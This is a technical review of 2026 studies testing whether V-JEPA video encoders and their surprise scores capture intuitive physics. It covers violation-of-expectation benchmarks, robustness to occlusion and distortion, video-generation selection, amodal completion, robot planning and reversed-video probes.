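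An impossible video can have a higher error than its partner at the violation but a lower error overall, or the reverse. In one pair, the impossible video's error was 0.069 higher where the violation occurred but 0.017 lower overall, so averaging turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In another, the impossible video's error was 0.032 lower at the violation, but small differences elsewhere left it 0.0007 higher overall, so the usual test counts the pair as a success.

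Xu and Cai compared the local and global verdicts on 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts set. Both verdicts were right on 47 pairs and both were wrong on 60. Only the local verdict was right on 24, and only the global one on 19, so they disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%.

That percentage changes over training. It comes from a small V-JEPA model early in its training on head-camera recordings of young children. By these counts, the global verdict was right on 44% of pairs and the local one on 47%, so neither beat guessing. The two verdicts agreed on about 89% of pairs before any training and again by the end, when accuracy was still around 50%.

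The larger differences in accuracy are better evidence that location matters. A V-JEPA trained on another set of children's recordings was about 80% accurate on continuity with the global score but 54% with the local one, which means much of its apparent success came from outside the violation. But local scoring raised the accuracy of the original V-JEPA with its large encoder from about 68% to 73%.

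In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had higher error for the *possible* event than for the impossible one at the place where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai tentatively suggest that this is because the possible video has a moving object there and the impossible one doesn't. An empty floor is easier to predict than a moving object. If they are right, the cause is similar to the one in the platform experiment, where the error also depended on the object's motion.

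The way a program combines errors over time can also change the result. Xie and Alanwar's accuracy on IntPhys with V-JEPA 2 fell from 84.2% to 70.0% when they replaced the fixed context with the lowest score over several context lengths. For a smaller V-JEPA 2, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 45.0%, which is worse than guessing. Their version of the lowest-score rule does not reproduce the published V-JEPA results, so they use it only to compare their own models. Noise also matters when possible and impossible videos get similar scores. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* plots the surprise score frame by frame for two IntPhys 2 pairs, and the two curves in each pair are nearly the same.

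### Magic tricks

Magic tricks are staged to violate viewers' expectations. Xie and Alanwar began their October 2026 study with filmed tricks, such as ones where an object disappears from a closed hand. They used three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and three collections of clips that human viewers had rated for surprise. They extracted a surprise signal in six ways, which included using the error over time, the error around the performer's hands and the error at the moment of the reveal.

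No signal matched the viewers' surprise better than motion energy, a measure of how much the picture changes from frame to frame. When Xie and Alanwar corrected the prediction error for motion, it did not match the rated moments either.

The test has serious limits, which the researchers acknowledge. In the collection with timed ratings, only 3 of the 99 surprising moments fell within a second of a closed hand reopening, so the measurements around the hands mostly missed what viewers were reacting to. Surprise at a trick also depends on following what the performer is pretending to do. The result is good evidence against using the score to detect humanlike surprise in real footage. But it can't distinguish a model with no expectation about the hidden object from one whose expectation doesn't show up in the score, so they then built a probe that examines the prediction for the hidden region.

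Even a close match with human responses can be misleading. Internò and colleagues compared a still-image network with published recordings of brain activity from 16 people, who watched one object go behind a screen and two come out. After the reveal, both the network's signal and a marker of working memory in the viewers' brains were higher than for the normal event. But while the objects were hidden and had to be remembered, the human marker stayed elevated and the network's signal dropped almost to zero.

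### What pairing cancels

Much of this evidence concerns clips scored on their own, but the surprise test works best on pairs. The original V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. Colour, for example, can't explain this result, because both videos in a pair have the same colours. Untrained networks score close to chance on those pairs, so the model must have learned something that distinguishes the two videos.

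The surprise score may reflect something other than physics, because pairing videos does not remove differences in how hard their endings are to predict, as happened with the platform videos. Even on a test that controls for this, a model might succeed by learning only that things usually move smoothly, which is true and useful but falls well short of a model of objects and forces.

### Choosing the least surprising video

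The most practical argument for the surprise score comes from video generation. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used V-JEPA 2 to select the least surprising of 16 generated versions of the same video. It tested this method on PhysicsIQ, a benchmark where a generator continues a filmed event for five seconds. The PhysicsIQ score measures how closely the continuation matches the real footage, mainly by comparing where and when things move.

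The table gives PhysicsIQ scores for three generators. MAGI-1 received three seconds of video to continue, and the other two received a single image. Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, judged whether each candidate obeyed the laws of physics.

| Selection method | MAGI-1 | Wan2.2 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.22 | 38.26 | 42.30 |
| VideoMAE pixel error | 54.71 | 37.91 | 42.94 |
| Qwen3-VL | 54.42 | 38.51 | 42.54 |
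| V-JEPA 2 surprise | 60.34 | 44.39 | 46.43 |

V-JEPA 2 improved all three generators by four to about six points, and the other methods hardly helped. Yuan and colleagues also used the score to steer MAGI-1 while it was generating. Steering and selection together reached 62.00, although steering alone brought no improvement (55.02). Human judges also slightly favored the videos made with steering and selection, finding them more physically plausible than ordinary MAGI-1 videos in 54.9% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

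These gains involve real filmed events and a measure unrelated to V-JEPA, so the surprise score must contain information about how events really continue. They don't establish that this information amounts to physics. Internò and colleagues raised MAGI-1's PhysicsIQ score from 50.01 to 64.50 by selecting among its videos with measures of how jerkily a still-image encoder's features change. On the same candidates, this worked better than V-JEPA 2's surprise score and took less time and memory. Generated videos often flicker or contain objects that jump or melt, and a selector can reject many of these videos without representing forces.

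Yuan and colleagues used V-JEPA 2 to select among videos that MAGI-1 generated from a text prompt alone. According to an automatic judge, selection raised the share of videos that were physically consistent from 25.0% to 32.8%, but lowered the share that followed the prompt from 54.4% to 45.3%. V-JEPA 2 doesn't receive the prompt, so selection can favor a video that leaves out a difficult event. Human judges saw little or no decline in how well the videos followed the prompt.

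Yuan and colleagues say that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent. They also acknowledge that selection often doesn't help with abrupt events, such as a bottle overflowing or a lit match bursting a balloon, or with mirror reflections and siphons, and that the score mixes physical plausibility with other perceptual qualities. Abrupt events are especially difficult for a method that rewards predictability, because a balloon that fails to burst may well be easier to predict than one that does.

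Picking the best of 16 videos optimises the score only mildly. Training a generator to maximise it is riskier, because the generator can learn to exploit whatever else the score responds to. *PhysForce* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA's prediction error as a training reward and warns that a generator can earn a high reward with static videos or visual artefacts. It therefore filters out videos with too little or too much motion, or with poor visual quality. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) reports the same preference for static videos in a reward based on an action-conditioned V-JEPA 2. To counter this, it subtracts part of the reward that the video would have earned if the robot had done nothing.

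This seems to contradict the experiment with frozen frames, in which stillness raised the error, but the set-ups differ. The frozen clips repeated one frame exactly, while a generated video in which nothing happens still varies slightly from frame to frame. The encoder in the frozen-frame experiment had also processed the target along with the context, whereas the reward in *PhysForce* comes from a predictor that receives only the context. No one has yet tested which of these differences matters, so anyone who uses the score needs to check how their own version responds to a motionless scene.

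## Missing patches and blurred boundaries

The surprise score depends on both an encoder and a predictor, so a bad score isn't enough to determine which of them failed. Researchers can test the encoder separately by damaging a video and checking whether a probe can still identify what is happening from the encoder's features. Alrasheed and colleagues did this for four encoders in May 2026.

### Four encoders and one probe

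Alrasheed and colleagues froze the four encoders, V-JEPA 2.1, V-JEPA 2, VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2, each in a version with about 300 million parameters. For each encoder, they trained a probe of the same design and size to identify the action in a clip. The clips came from Something-Something v2, whose videos of people handling objects fall into 174 categories such as "pushing something from left to right". They trained the probes on intact clips, then damaged the test clips and counted how often each probe still identified the action correctly. They repeated most of the tests on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view, with 106 categories.

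On intact Something-Something clips, accuracy was 71.8% for V-JEPA 2.1, 70.1% for V-JEPA 2, 51.8% for VideoMAEv2 and 29.9% for VideoPrism. VideoPrism's score is suspiciously low, because Zhao and colleagues, who built it, reported 63.6% on the same dataset for a smaller version, also with a frozen encoder. They used a different probe, but that hardly seems enough to explain a gap of more than 30 points, so this set-up may suit VideoPrism badly. It does suit V-JEPA, whose original version scored 70.3%, close to the 69.5% its developers published.

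### Missing patches

Alrasheed and colleagues hid parts of the clips in three ways. They moved a grey square, up to half as wide as the frame's shorter side, diagonally across the picture. They froze the picture by repeating one frame for up to 62.5% of the clip. They also divided the clip into blocks the size of a V-JEPA tubelet and blanked 10, 30 or 50% of them at random.

Blanking half of the blocks lowered accuracy the most. V-JEPA 2.1's probe classified the action correctly in 46.1% of these clips, compared with 63.6% of a similar sample of intact clips, while VideoPrism's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1 therefore kept nearly three quarters of its accuracy and VideoPrism about an eighth. Yet VideoPrism's features barely changed. Their cosine similarity to the features of the intact clips stayed above 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

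Stable features can be useless if the stable part is common to all videos. Suppose an encoder outputs (10, 0.5) for a clip of pushing and (10, −0.5) for a clip of pulling. Only the second number distinguishes the actions, but the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 99.75/100.25, or about 0.995. If missing patches turned one vector into the other, the probe would predict the wrong action despite the high similarity. VideoPrism's features seem to have a large shared part, because even replacing a clip with pure noise leaves the similarity above 0.77.

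Alrasheed and colleagues also labelled each clip by its nearest neighbours among the intact clips. With VideoPrism's features, this simple classifier gave a clip the same label before and after the damage only 7.2% of the time, so the problem isn't only in the trained probe. They suggest that contrastive training is responsible, because it pulls all clips of a concept together and so removes the differences between similar actions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and VideoPrism's low score on intact clips makes it a poor model to generalise from.

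A low score is also ambiguous because the probes were trained only on intact clips. The features may have lost the information, or they may still contain it in a form the probes can't decode. V-JEPA 2.1's high score is easier to interpret, since its features must still contain enough information to identify the action.

The results on the kitchen videos were similar. For each probe, the table gives accuracy on damaged clips as a share of accuracy on intact clips, averaged over three levels of damage. It includes the original V-JEPA, which Alrasheed and colleagues added to check the effect of training data.

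| Encoder | Intact accuracy (%) | Kept with grey square (%) | Kept with frozen frames (%) | Kept with missing patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2 | 96.9 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7 | 93.6 | 87.9 | 71.2 |
| V-JEPA | 64.3 | 90.5 | 84.9 | 56.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0 | 92.2 | 81.7 | 54.0 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 30.0 |

The original V-JEPA's results are hard to reconcile with Alrasheed and colleagues' argument that predicting features instead of pixels is the key to this robustness. They base the argument on V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2, which both train with masks and differ mainly in what they predict. Although V-JEPA predicts features, it kept hardly more of its accuracy than VideoMAEv2 with missing patches, and slightly less with the grey square. The gap between V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, which have the same training objective, is about five times as large as the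 gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2. V-JEPA 2 trained on eleven times as many clips as V-JEPA and processes 64 frames at a time instead of 16.

Resolution may matter too. V-JEPA 2.1 divides each frame into 576 patches and VideoMAEv2 divides it into 196, so a blank block of 16 by 16 pixels covers about a third as much of the scene for V-JEPA 2.1. Smaller gaps should be easier to fill in, even when the total missing area is the same.

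The models also differ in their training data. V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 were trained on Something-Something clips, without the labels, and Mur-Labadia and colleagues tripled the weight of these clips for V-JEPA 2.1. VideoPrism's developers deliberately excluded the training sets of all their benchmarks. The kitchen results make it unlikely that familiarity with the clips explains everything. The matched size is also a little misleading, because Meta trained the 300-million-parameter V-JEPA 2.1 to imitate a two-billion-parameter model. In their discussion of limitations, Alrasheed and colleagues accept that isolating the effect of the objective would require retraining every model under the same conditions. They describe their results there as consistent with such an effect, which is a fairer summary than the claim about prediction space.

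None of these tests requires object permanence. The encoder receives the whole clip at once, and the grey square keeps moving and covers at most a quarter of a square picture, so anything it hides at one moment is usually visible at another. With randomly blanked blocks, each spot in a 16-frame clip has eight chances to be visible, and when half of the blocks are missing it stays hidden throughout only about once in 256 times. A probe can recognise "pushing something from left to right" from the hand and a few glimpses of the object. It doesn't have to locate the object while it's out of sight, as it would for a coin in a closed hand.

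### Blurred and bent outlines

Alrasheed and colleagues also applied six kinds of image damage at three severity levels. Motion blur and brightness changes harmed V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 the least. Elastic distortion, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber, was by far the worst for the encoders as a group. At the highest severity on Something-Something, every encoder kept less than a tenth of its accuracy.

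The kitchen results include averages with and without elastic distortion, so we can calculate how much accuracy each encoder kept under that distortion alone.

| Encoder | Kept under the other five (%) | Kept under elastic distortion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 97.2 | 37 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 93.9 | 45 |
| V-JEPA | 93.1 | 59 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 90.2 | 35 |
| VideoPrism | 70.4 | 46 |

V-JEPA 2.1, the newest of the three versions, is the least robust here, although it is the most robust on everything else. It also got fewer clips correct than the original V-JEPA (about 29% compared with about 38%), so its lower robustness isn't explained by Alrasheed and colleagues' point that a strong encoder has more accuracy to lose.

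Blur softens a cup's edges but leaves the cup in the right place and on the right path. Elastic distortion bends the cup's outline, but it also moves textures and changes the distances between objects, so the wrong outline may not be why the encoders handle distortion worse than blur. Alrasheed and colleagues also don't say whether the program bends every frame in the same way. Consistent bending would keep motion smooth and make only the shapes wrong, but bending that changes from frame to frame would make everything in the scene wobble, and the test would partly be one of disrupted motion. The encoders might also handle blur better because ordinary footage is full of motion blur and almost never bends. A better test of boundaries would bend the outline of a single object and leave the rest of the video alone.

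### Pretended actions

Something-Something includes clips of people pretending to do things, such as pouring from an empty jug or reaching for an object without picking it up. The movement looks much like the real action and differs mainly in that an expected physical effect doesn't happen. Alrasheed and colleagues used 1,992 of these clips, in 22 categories. They classed 13 categories as highly sensitive to detail because only a fine cue, such as an empty grasp, shows that the action is fake. They classed the other nine as recognisable from larger movements.

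Both V-JEPA models did better than VideoMAEv2 in almost every category, and the gap was wider in the highly sensitive categories. This is evidence against the idea that a model has to reconstruct pixels to pick up small details. All four encoders had trouble with the same two categories: pretending to twist something and pretending to take something from somewhere.

The result doesn't establish that V-JEPA detects contact. People who pretend tend to exaggerate, and a probe trained on labelled examples of pretending can learn their mannerisms. The grouping also confounds detail with size, since all 13 highly sensitive categories involve small objects and only one of the other nine does. A smaller version of VideoMAE, whose developers had trained all its weights on labelled Something-Something clips, also did about as well on the pretended actions as frozen V-JEPA 2. A model first trained to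 reconstruct pixels can evidently learn the relevant cues if its later training rewards them.

Other experiments measure contact more directly. *Touch-JEPA* (Kweon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) further trained a small V-JEPA 2.1 encoder on videos of hands to predict hidden features at points on the hand's surface. This training used no touch measurements, but the probes later fitted to the frozen features did. On three sets of human-hand recordings, the probes detected contact better than the supervised models used for comparison. But the network also receives an estimate of the hand's shape and position, so the result doesn't show how much information about contact V-JEPA 2.1's own features contain. The hand's pose is also nearly the same when someone convincingly pretends to touch an object as when they really touch it.

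*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) looked for individual features that respond to hands and objects. One was active in five clips where a hand changed its grip on an object or moved the object. Others seemed to respond to a hand approaching an object or pressing on it. These interpretations are tentative because the researchers checked only five clips per feature by eye.

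### A loss for the visible patches

V-JEPA 2 appeared to represent the boundaries between objects poorly. Mur-Labadia and colleagues mapped its features to colours, giving similar colours to patches with similar features, and the maps were noisy and showed only fragments of objects. They also trained a linear probe on the features to assign every part of a photograph to a category such as "wall" or "chair". V-JEPA 2 scored 22.2 out of 100 on the ADE20K dataset by mIoU, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each category by the total area they cover, then averages over the categories.

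They suspected the loss. In V-JEPA 2, training grades the predictor only on the hidden tubelets. Nothing requires the vector for a visible tubelet to describe what is at that spot, so the encoder can use it to store a summary of the whole scene if that helps to predict the hidden parts. For V-JEPA 2.1, Mur-Labadia and colleagues therefore added a second term that grades the visible tubelets too:

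L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖error at i‖₁ + (1/|C|) Σ λᵢ ‖error at i‖₁, with λᵢ = λ/√dᵢ

The first sum runs over the set M of hidden tubelets and the second over the set C of visible ones. The error is the difference between the predictor's output for a tubelet and the target encoder's vector for it. The weight of a visible tubelet depends on dᵢ, its distance to the nearest hidden one. A tubelet next to a hidden area has weight λ, and one four steps away has half that. The weights matter because the predictor can take a shortcut on visible tubelets by copying their features.

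Adding this term raised the segmentation score from 22.2 to 33.8, and the maps showed whole dog heads and car wheels. But accuracy on Something-Something fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying both terms at several depths of the encoder brought accuracy back to 72.1% and raised segmentation to 38.6. More images, a larger encoder and higher resolution improved the results further. With about a billion parameters, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 47.8 on segmentation, compared with 24.4 for V-JEPA 2 at the same size. *MV-JEPA* (2026) retested the released V-JEPA 2.1 and reported 47.2.

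V-JEPA 2.1's features are also more consistent over time than V-JEPA 2's. In one test, a program starts with an object's outline in the first frame of a video and tracks it through the later frames by matching features, with no further training. On the DAVIS dataset, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 68.1 and V-JEPA 2 scored 52.5 on a combined measure of region overlap and contour accuracy.

V-JEPA 2's blurry maps are therefore weak evidence about whether it represents objects. Before the other changes, the term that made the maps clearer made the model worse at recognising actions, so a clearer map does not necessarily mean a better record of what is happening. The outlines may also have been present in earlier layers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a still-image transformer and found that boundary information peaked in the middle layers, with an average precision of 0.833, and dropped to 0.617 by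 the last layer, hardly better than the 0.60 of an untrained network. If V-JEPA 2 is similar, a map of its last layer would look blurry even if earlier layers contained clear outlines. This may be why applying the loss at several depths helps, since it carries local information through to the last layer.

In this case, much of the failure came from the training objective. The encoder could represent local structure once the loss included a term for it. It's still unclear whether the same is true of physics, because nobody knows of a single missing loss term that would bring out the ability to model it.

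### Completing a partly hidden object

Amodal segmentation requires a model to outline a whole object, including the part hidden behind something else. The model therefore has to represent something out of view, which ordinary segmentation of a photograph doesn't require. *OccJEPA* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used V-JEPA 2.1's predictor for this task.

Their program receives the outline of the visible part of an object, for example a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car. It drops every tubelet less than a quarter covered by the visible part, including those showing the car and the street, and the predictor fills in the gaps. Zhang and colleagues then checked the predicted features at the positions where the hidden part was. They counted a position as complete if its features were closer to those of the visible pedestrian than to those of the background.

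Meta's released predictor completed 11.4% of the hidden positions. After fine-tuning on videos with labelled outlines, it completed 66.5% and wrongly extended the object into 3.6% of the background. A predictor with the same design and fine-tuning, but random starting weights, completed 6.6%.

The low initial score is probably due to the training target. When V-JEPA's training masks the area where the legs would be, the correct answer is the features of the car, because the clip shows the car there. Training never rewards the predictor for inferring the legs behind the car. But the pretrained weights were a far better starting point than random ones, so the predictor must have learned something useful about how objects continue.

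The final segmentation scores support this. On SAIL-VOS, a set of videos from a computer game, the average overlap for the hidden region was 35.2 out of 100 without a predictor, 37.3 with one that started from random weights and 43.7 with the pretrained one. Training to predict pixels instead of features also helped. VideoMAE's pixel decoder raised its own encoder's score by 9.8 points, though the V-JEPA version of the same size scored 2.6 points higher. Both kinds of training seem to teach a network how partly visible shapes continue.

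This still falls short of object permanence, because part of the object usually remains in view and the program receives its outline. The predictor's precision is also limited. It works in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a diffusion model that draws individual pixels does better when less than a fifth of an object is hidden. This limit matters for contact because the gap between two objects that nearly touch can be much smaller than a patch. *V-JEPA Hand* (2026) shows feature maps in which hands and the objects they hold often have distinct patterns, but these maps are only illustrations, and they come from an encoder that was trained further on hands. None of these experiments specifically measures how accurate an outline is where two objects touch.

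### Planning with damaged images

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested whether the differences between encoders matter for controlling a robot. They attached a small new predictor to each frozen encoder and trained it on a simulated robot arm to predict the next features from past features and the arm's actions. A planner then tried out action sequences in the predictor to find ones that would bring the features close to those of a subgoal image from a successful demonstration. The robot had to open a drawer or close a door.

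The table gives the percentage of 60 attempts that succeeded. The missing patches here made up 30% of the video.

| Encoder | Intact images | Impulse noise | Snow | Missing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.3 | 41.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 21.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| VideoPrism | 31.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

None of the predictors had trained on the task of opening a window. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts, V-JEPA 2 in 34, VideoPrism in 5 and VideoMAEv2 in none.

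A planner might succeed without a working predictor by choosing whatever action made the current features look more like the subgoal. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this by replacing the trained predictor with one that had random weights. With V-JEPA 2.1 and snow, successes at closing the door fell from 28 of 30 to none. With V-JEPA 2 and intact images, successes at opening the drawer fell from 30 of 30 to none, but successes at closing the door fell only from 28 to 27. The robot evidently needs a model of what will happen to open the drawer or to close the door in snow, but not to close the door with intact images. The researchers report no such control for missing patches.

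The snow results also show that robustness varied by task. V-JEPA 2.1's 46.7% success rate reflects 28 successes in 60 attempts, all of them at closing the door. It never opened the drawer, which requires a precise grip on the handle.

These predictions came from the small predictor that Alrasheed and colleagues trained on the simulation, not from the one that V-JEPA learned from video. The experiment is therefore evidence that V-JEPA's features are a good basis for learning dynamics, but it doesn't show how much V-JEPA had already learned about dynamics. Better predictions may not be the reason for the gap in planning success. Five steps ahead, the furthest the planner predicts, the predicted position of the object was off by 19.2 millimetres with V-JEPA 2.1 and 22.3 with VideoMAEv2, which hardly seems enough to explain success rates of 98% and 35%. The planner chooses actions by comparing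 features, so distances between V-JEPA's features may be a better guide to how close the robot is to its goal.

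## Reversed, shuffled and frozen video

Reordering a video's frames, repeating one of them or running the clip backwards changes the timing but leaves each frame intact. Alrasheed and colleagues tested all three changes with the frozen encoders and probes from their tests of damaged pictures. They used 1,738 clips from Something-Something v2, spread evenly over its categories. On the intact clips, accuracy was 63.6% for V-JEPA 2.1, 61.6% for V-JEPA 2, 43.5% for VideoMAEv2 and 20.6% for VideoPrism.

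### Shuffled and frozen frames

Three of the tests reorder the frames. A segment shuffle cuts the clip into short runs and rearranges them, so the motion within each run stays smooth. A random shuffle puts all the frames in random order. Interleaving mixes frames from different parts of the clip. All four encoders kept moderate accuracy under the segment shuffle. Interleaving did much more harm, especially to VideoMAEv2, whose accuracy and feature similarity collapsed.

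Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that the encoders rely mainly on the large-scale order of events rather than on the order of neighbouring frames, because the segment shuffle alone causes most of the drop in feature similarity that a random shuffle causes. But the accuracy results seem to support the opposite conclusion, since the probes still work when the large-scale order is gone and only short stretches of smooth motion remain. That makes sense for this dataset because half a second of "pushing something from left to right" is usually enough to recognise it.

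Repeating a single frame removes the motion altogether. The average cosine similarity between the features of the frozen and original clips was 0.863 for VideoPrism, 0.603 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.343 for V-JEPA 2. VideoPrism's figure is less informative than it looks, because its features stay similar even when noise replaces the clip, and its accuracy on frozen clips was close to chance. Freezing the clip changes V-JEPA 2.1's features much less than V-JEPA 2's, so the newer model's features seem to depend less on motion.

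Two smaller results are weak evidence. V-JEPA 2.1's features were closest to those of the frozen middle frame, which Alrasheed and colleagues take as a sign that the model integrates information over time. But the middle frame is also the one nearest in time to all the others. Replacing a clip with noise changed V-JEPA 2.1's features slightly less when the noise was the same in every frame than when it varied, which they attribute to predictive training. But the difference in similarity was only 0.014, and V-JEPA 2, which also had predictive training, showed almost no difference.

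### A score for direction

Accuracy is a poor measure for reversed clips, because the right answer can change. When "pushing something from left to right" runs backwards, the hand and the object move from right to left with the hand in front, which looks like pulling. If the features register direction, the probe should switch to the opposite label. Alrasheed and colleagues measure this with what they call the Directional Semantic Coherence Score:

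DSCS = r_sem × (1 − cos_rev)

r_sem is the share of label changes under reversal in which the new label is an opposite of the old one, such as "close" for "open". cos_rev is the cosine similarity between the features of the original and reversed clips. The score is r_sem × (1 − cos_rev). On the kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2 had an r_sem of 0.771 and a cos_rev of 0.366, so its score was 0.771 × 0.634 = 0.489. VideoPrism's score was 0.425 × 0.149 = 0.063.

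The last column of the table comes from a separate test, which used linear probes to distinguish between opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. The test covered 17 such pairs, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Encoder | r_sem | 1 − cos_rev | DSCS | Opposite actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.798 | 0.633 | 0.505 | 67.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.771 | 0.634 | 0.489 | 66.0 |
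| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.811 | 0.518 | 0.420 | 63.1 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.609 | 0.435 | 0.265 | 56.8 |
| VideoPrism | 0.425 | 0.149 | 0.063 | 60.7 |

The V-JEPA models lead on every measure, but the DSCS exaggerates the differences. When V-JEPA 2's label changes, it changes to an opposite action 1.8 times as often as VideoPrism's does, while its features move 4.3 times as far. Most of the nearly eightfold gap in DSCS therefore comes from the distance, and VideoPrism's features hardly move whatever happens to the clip. VideoPrism did better than VideoMAEv2 on the opposite actions, although its DSCS is only a quarter as high. Even the best probe got about a third of the pairs wrong. A still frame may also sometimes be enough to identify the action, because a fridge door, for example, ends up open in one clip and closed in the other.

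An encoder with no information about direction could also produce a large distance. Alrasheed and colleagues compare features position by position, and after reversal the first position holds the end of the clip. An encoder that described each moment separately would therefore get a large distance for any clip in which the picture changes. Putting the reversed features back in their original order before the comparison would avoid this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

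*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared how several encoders represent 1,200 Something-Something clips and their reversed versions, after realigning the reversed clips' features to the original frame order. SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, processes each frame separately. Reversal therefore only reorders its features, and the difference after realignment is exactly zero. The paper also tested whether reversal shifts the features of different clips in the same direction. Among the video encoders, only V-JEPA 2.1 showed a clearly shared shift. VideoMAE scored 0.003 on a scale where 1 means that every clip shifts by the same vector and random directions give about 0.001.

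A probe could tell forward clips from backward ones 80.8% of the time with V-JEPA 2.1 features and 65.3% of the time with SigLIP features. The V-JEPA 2.1 result supports Alrasheed and colleagues' main finding. The SigLIP result is evidence against one of their arguments, that any information about direction must come from the encoder because the encoder is frozen. SigLIP's features don't encode direction at any single position, so the probe must have extracted it by comparing positions.

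### Masks with no forward direction

Alrasheed and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's sensitivity to playback direction to forecasting, but the standard masks described by Bardes and colleagues do not involve forecasting. With those masks, a clip played backwards would be an equally valid training example.

Bardes and colleagues tried masks closer to those Alrasheed and colleagues describe. In one version, the encoder received only the first 12 of the 16 frames, with blocks hidden in those frames too. A probe on the resulting model classified 63.6% of Something-Something clips correctly, compared with 67.4% for the standard masks. With only the first six frames, accuracy fell to 49.8%. They kept the standard masks and did not test these other models on reversed video, so it is unknown whether forward prediction made them more sensitive to the direction of time.

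A network can still learn about motion from masks that have no forward direction. When a ball rolls from a visible part of the picture into a hidden one, the network has to infer the ball's direction and speed to predict where it is at each moment. But VideoMAE also trains with tube masks, so the masks don't explain why V-JEPA is more sensitive to reversal than VideoMAEv2. Predicting features instead of pixels might explain it, but these models also differ in training data and other details.

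Kim and colleagues make a related mathematical argument. They assume that the masks and training videos are symmetric in time, and that training always leads to essentially the same features. Under these assumptions, reversing a clip applies a fixed linear transformation to its features. The features can then encode which way things move without favouring either direction. Real videos are not symmetric in time, so a network could still learn a preference for forward motion from the footage, but not from the standard masks.

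Training on more footage doesn't seem to strengthen the effect. V-JEPA 2 trained on far more clips than the original V-JEPA, yet their cos_rev values are almost the same, at 0.366 and 0.367 on the kitchen videos and 0.408 and 0.391 on Something-Something. V-JEPA 2.1 is less sensitive, with values of 0.482 and 0.578. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that longer clips and higher resolution give the later models more appearance information to rely on. But V-JEPA 2 already had longer clips than V-JEPA, with no loss of sensitivity. Another possible cause, so far untested, is the loss term that V-JEPA 2.1 added for visible tubelets. It trains each feature to describe its own spot in the video, and most spots look much the same whether the video plays forward or backward.

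### Information that training never required

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a language model attached to V-JEPA 2.1 uses the timing information in that model's features. Each of their 540 test videos showed two copies of a clip, one above the other, and the task was to identify whether one played faster, slower or at the same speed as the other. A linear probe on the frozen features was correct 86.7% of the time, while the language model, trained on ordinary captions and questions, was correct 33.7% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

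They then added training questions about clips that had been reversed, mirrored, re-timed or otherwise altered, with answers that depended on the alteration rather than the scene. Accuracy on the same test rose to 92.8%, with the encoder still frozen. When SigLIP replaced V-JEPA, the same amount of training on these questions brought accuracy to only 34.8%. Ordinary captions and questions had never required the language model to read speed, so its first score didn't show what V-JEPA's features contained. The failure clearly came from what training rewarded, but it occurred in a system built on V-JEPA, not in V-JEPA's own predictor.

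### Which events look wrong in reverse

The switch from "push" to "pull" is evidence about direction and not about physics, because the reversed clip is a possible event. To choose "pulling from right to left", a probe needs to know which way the object moves and on which side of it the hand is. It needs no information about force or friction. The probe also has to choose one of the labels it was trained on, so it has no way to indicate that a clip shows something impossible. (Direction is not even the first motion variable to appear in the network. Joseph and colleagues found that speed is readable from earlier layers.)

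Whether reversal breaks a physical law depends on the event. Consider a ball thrown upwards with speed v₀, whose height after t seconds is

h(t) = v₀t − ½gt²

Playing a video of a falling ball backwards reverses the ball's velocity but not its acceleration, which remains g downwards, so the ball looks as if it is rising after a throw. A swinging pendulum, an orbiting planet and a collision between very hard balls also obey the laws of physics in reverse, as long as they lose almost no energy to heat.

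Friction and drag are different because they always act against the motion. If drag slows a ball at a rate proportional to its speed, then dv/dt = −cv, and the reversed video shows dv/dt = +cv, a ball that speeds up by itself. Bounces lose energy too. A ball that keeps half its speed at each bounce rises to a quarter of its previous height, so in reverse each bounce is four times as high as the one before. A glass that reassembles itself is slightly different, because the motion of its molecules would break no law of mechanics. But that motion is so improbable that nobody will ever film it.

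A network with a perfect model of physics should predict a reversed video of a pendulum as well as the original, but a test that treats every reversed clip as impossible would count this as a failure. Such a test could also credit a network with knowing physics when it has only learned people's habits. People rarely walk backwards, so a network could predict forward footage of walking better than reversed footage, even though no law of physics prevents walking backwards.

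### Flips and reversals of the same videos

Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, re-examined V-JEPA's surprise by separating motion from physics. They noted that an object that teleports breaks a physical law but also produces an unnatural pattern of motion in the image, and either could raise the surprise score. So they flipped videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, flipped them upside down or ran them backwards. All three changes preserve the basic statistics of motion. A left-right flip keeps every event plausible, while the other two make events implausible when gravity or momentum is involved.

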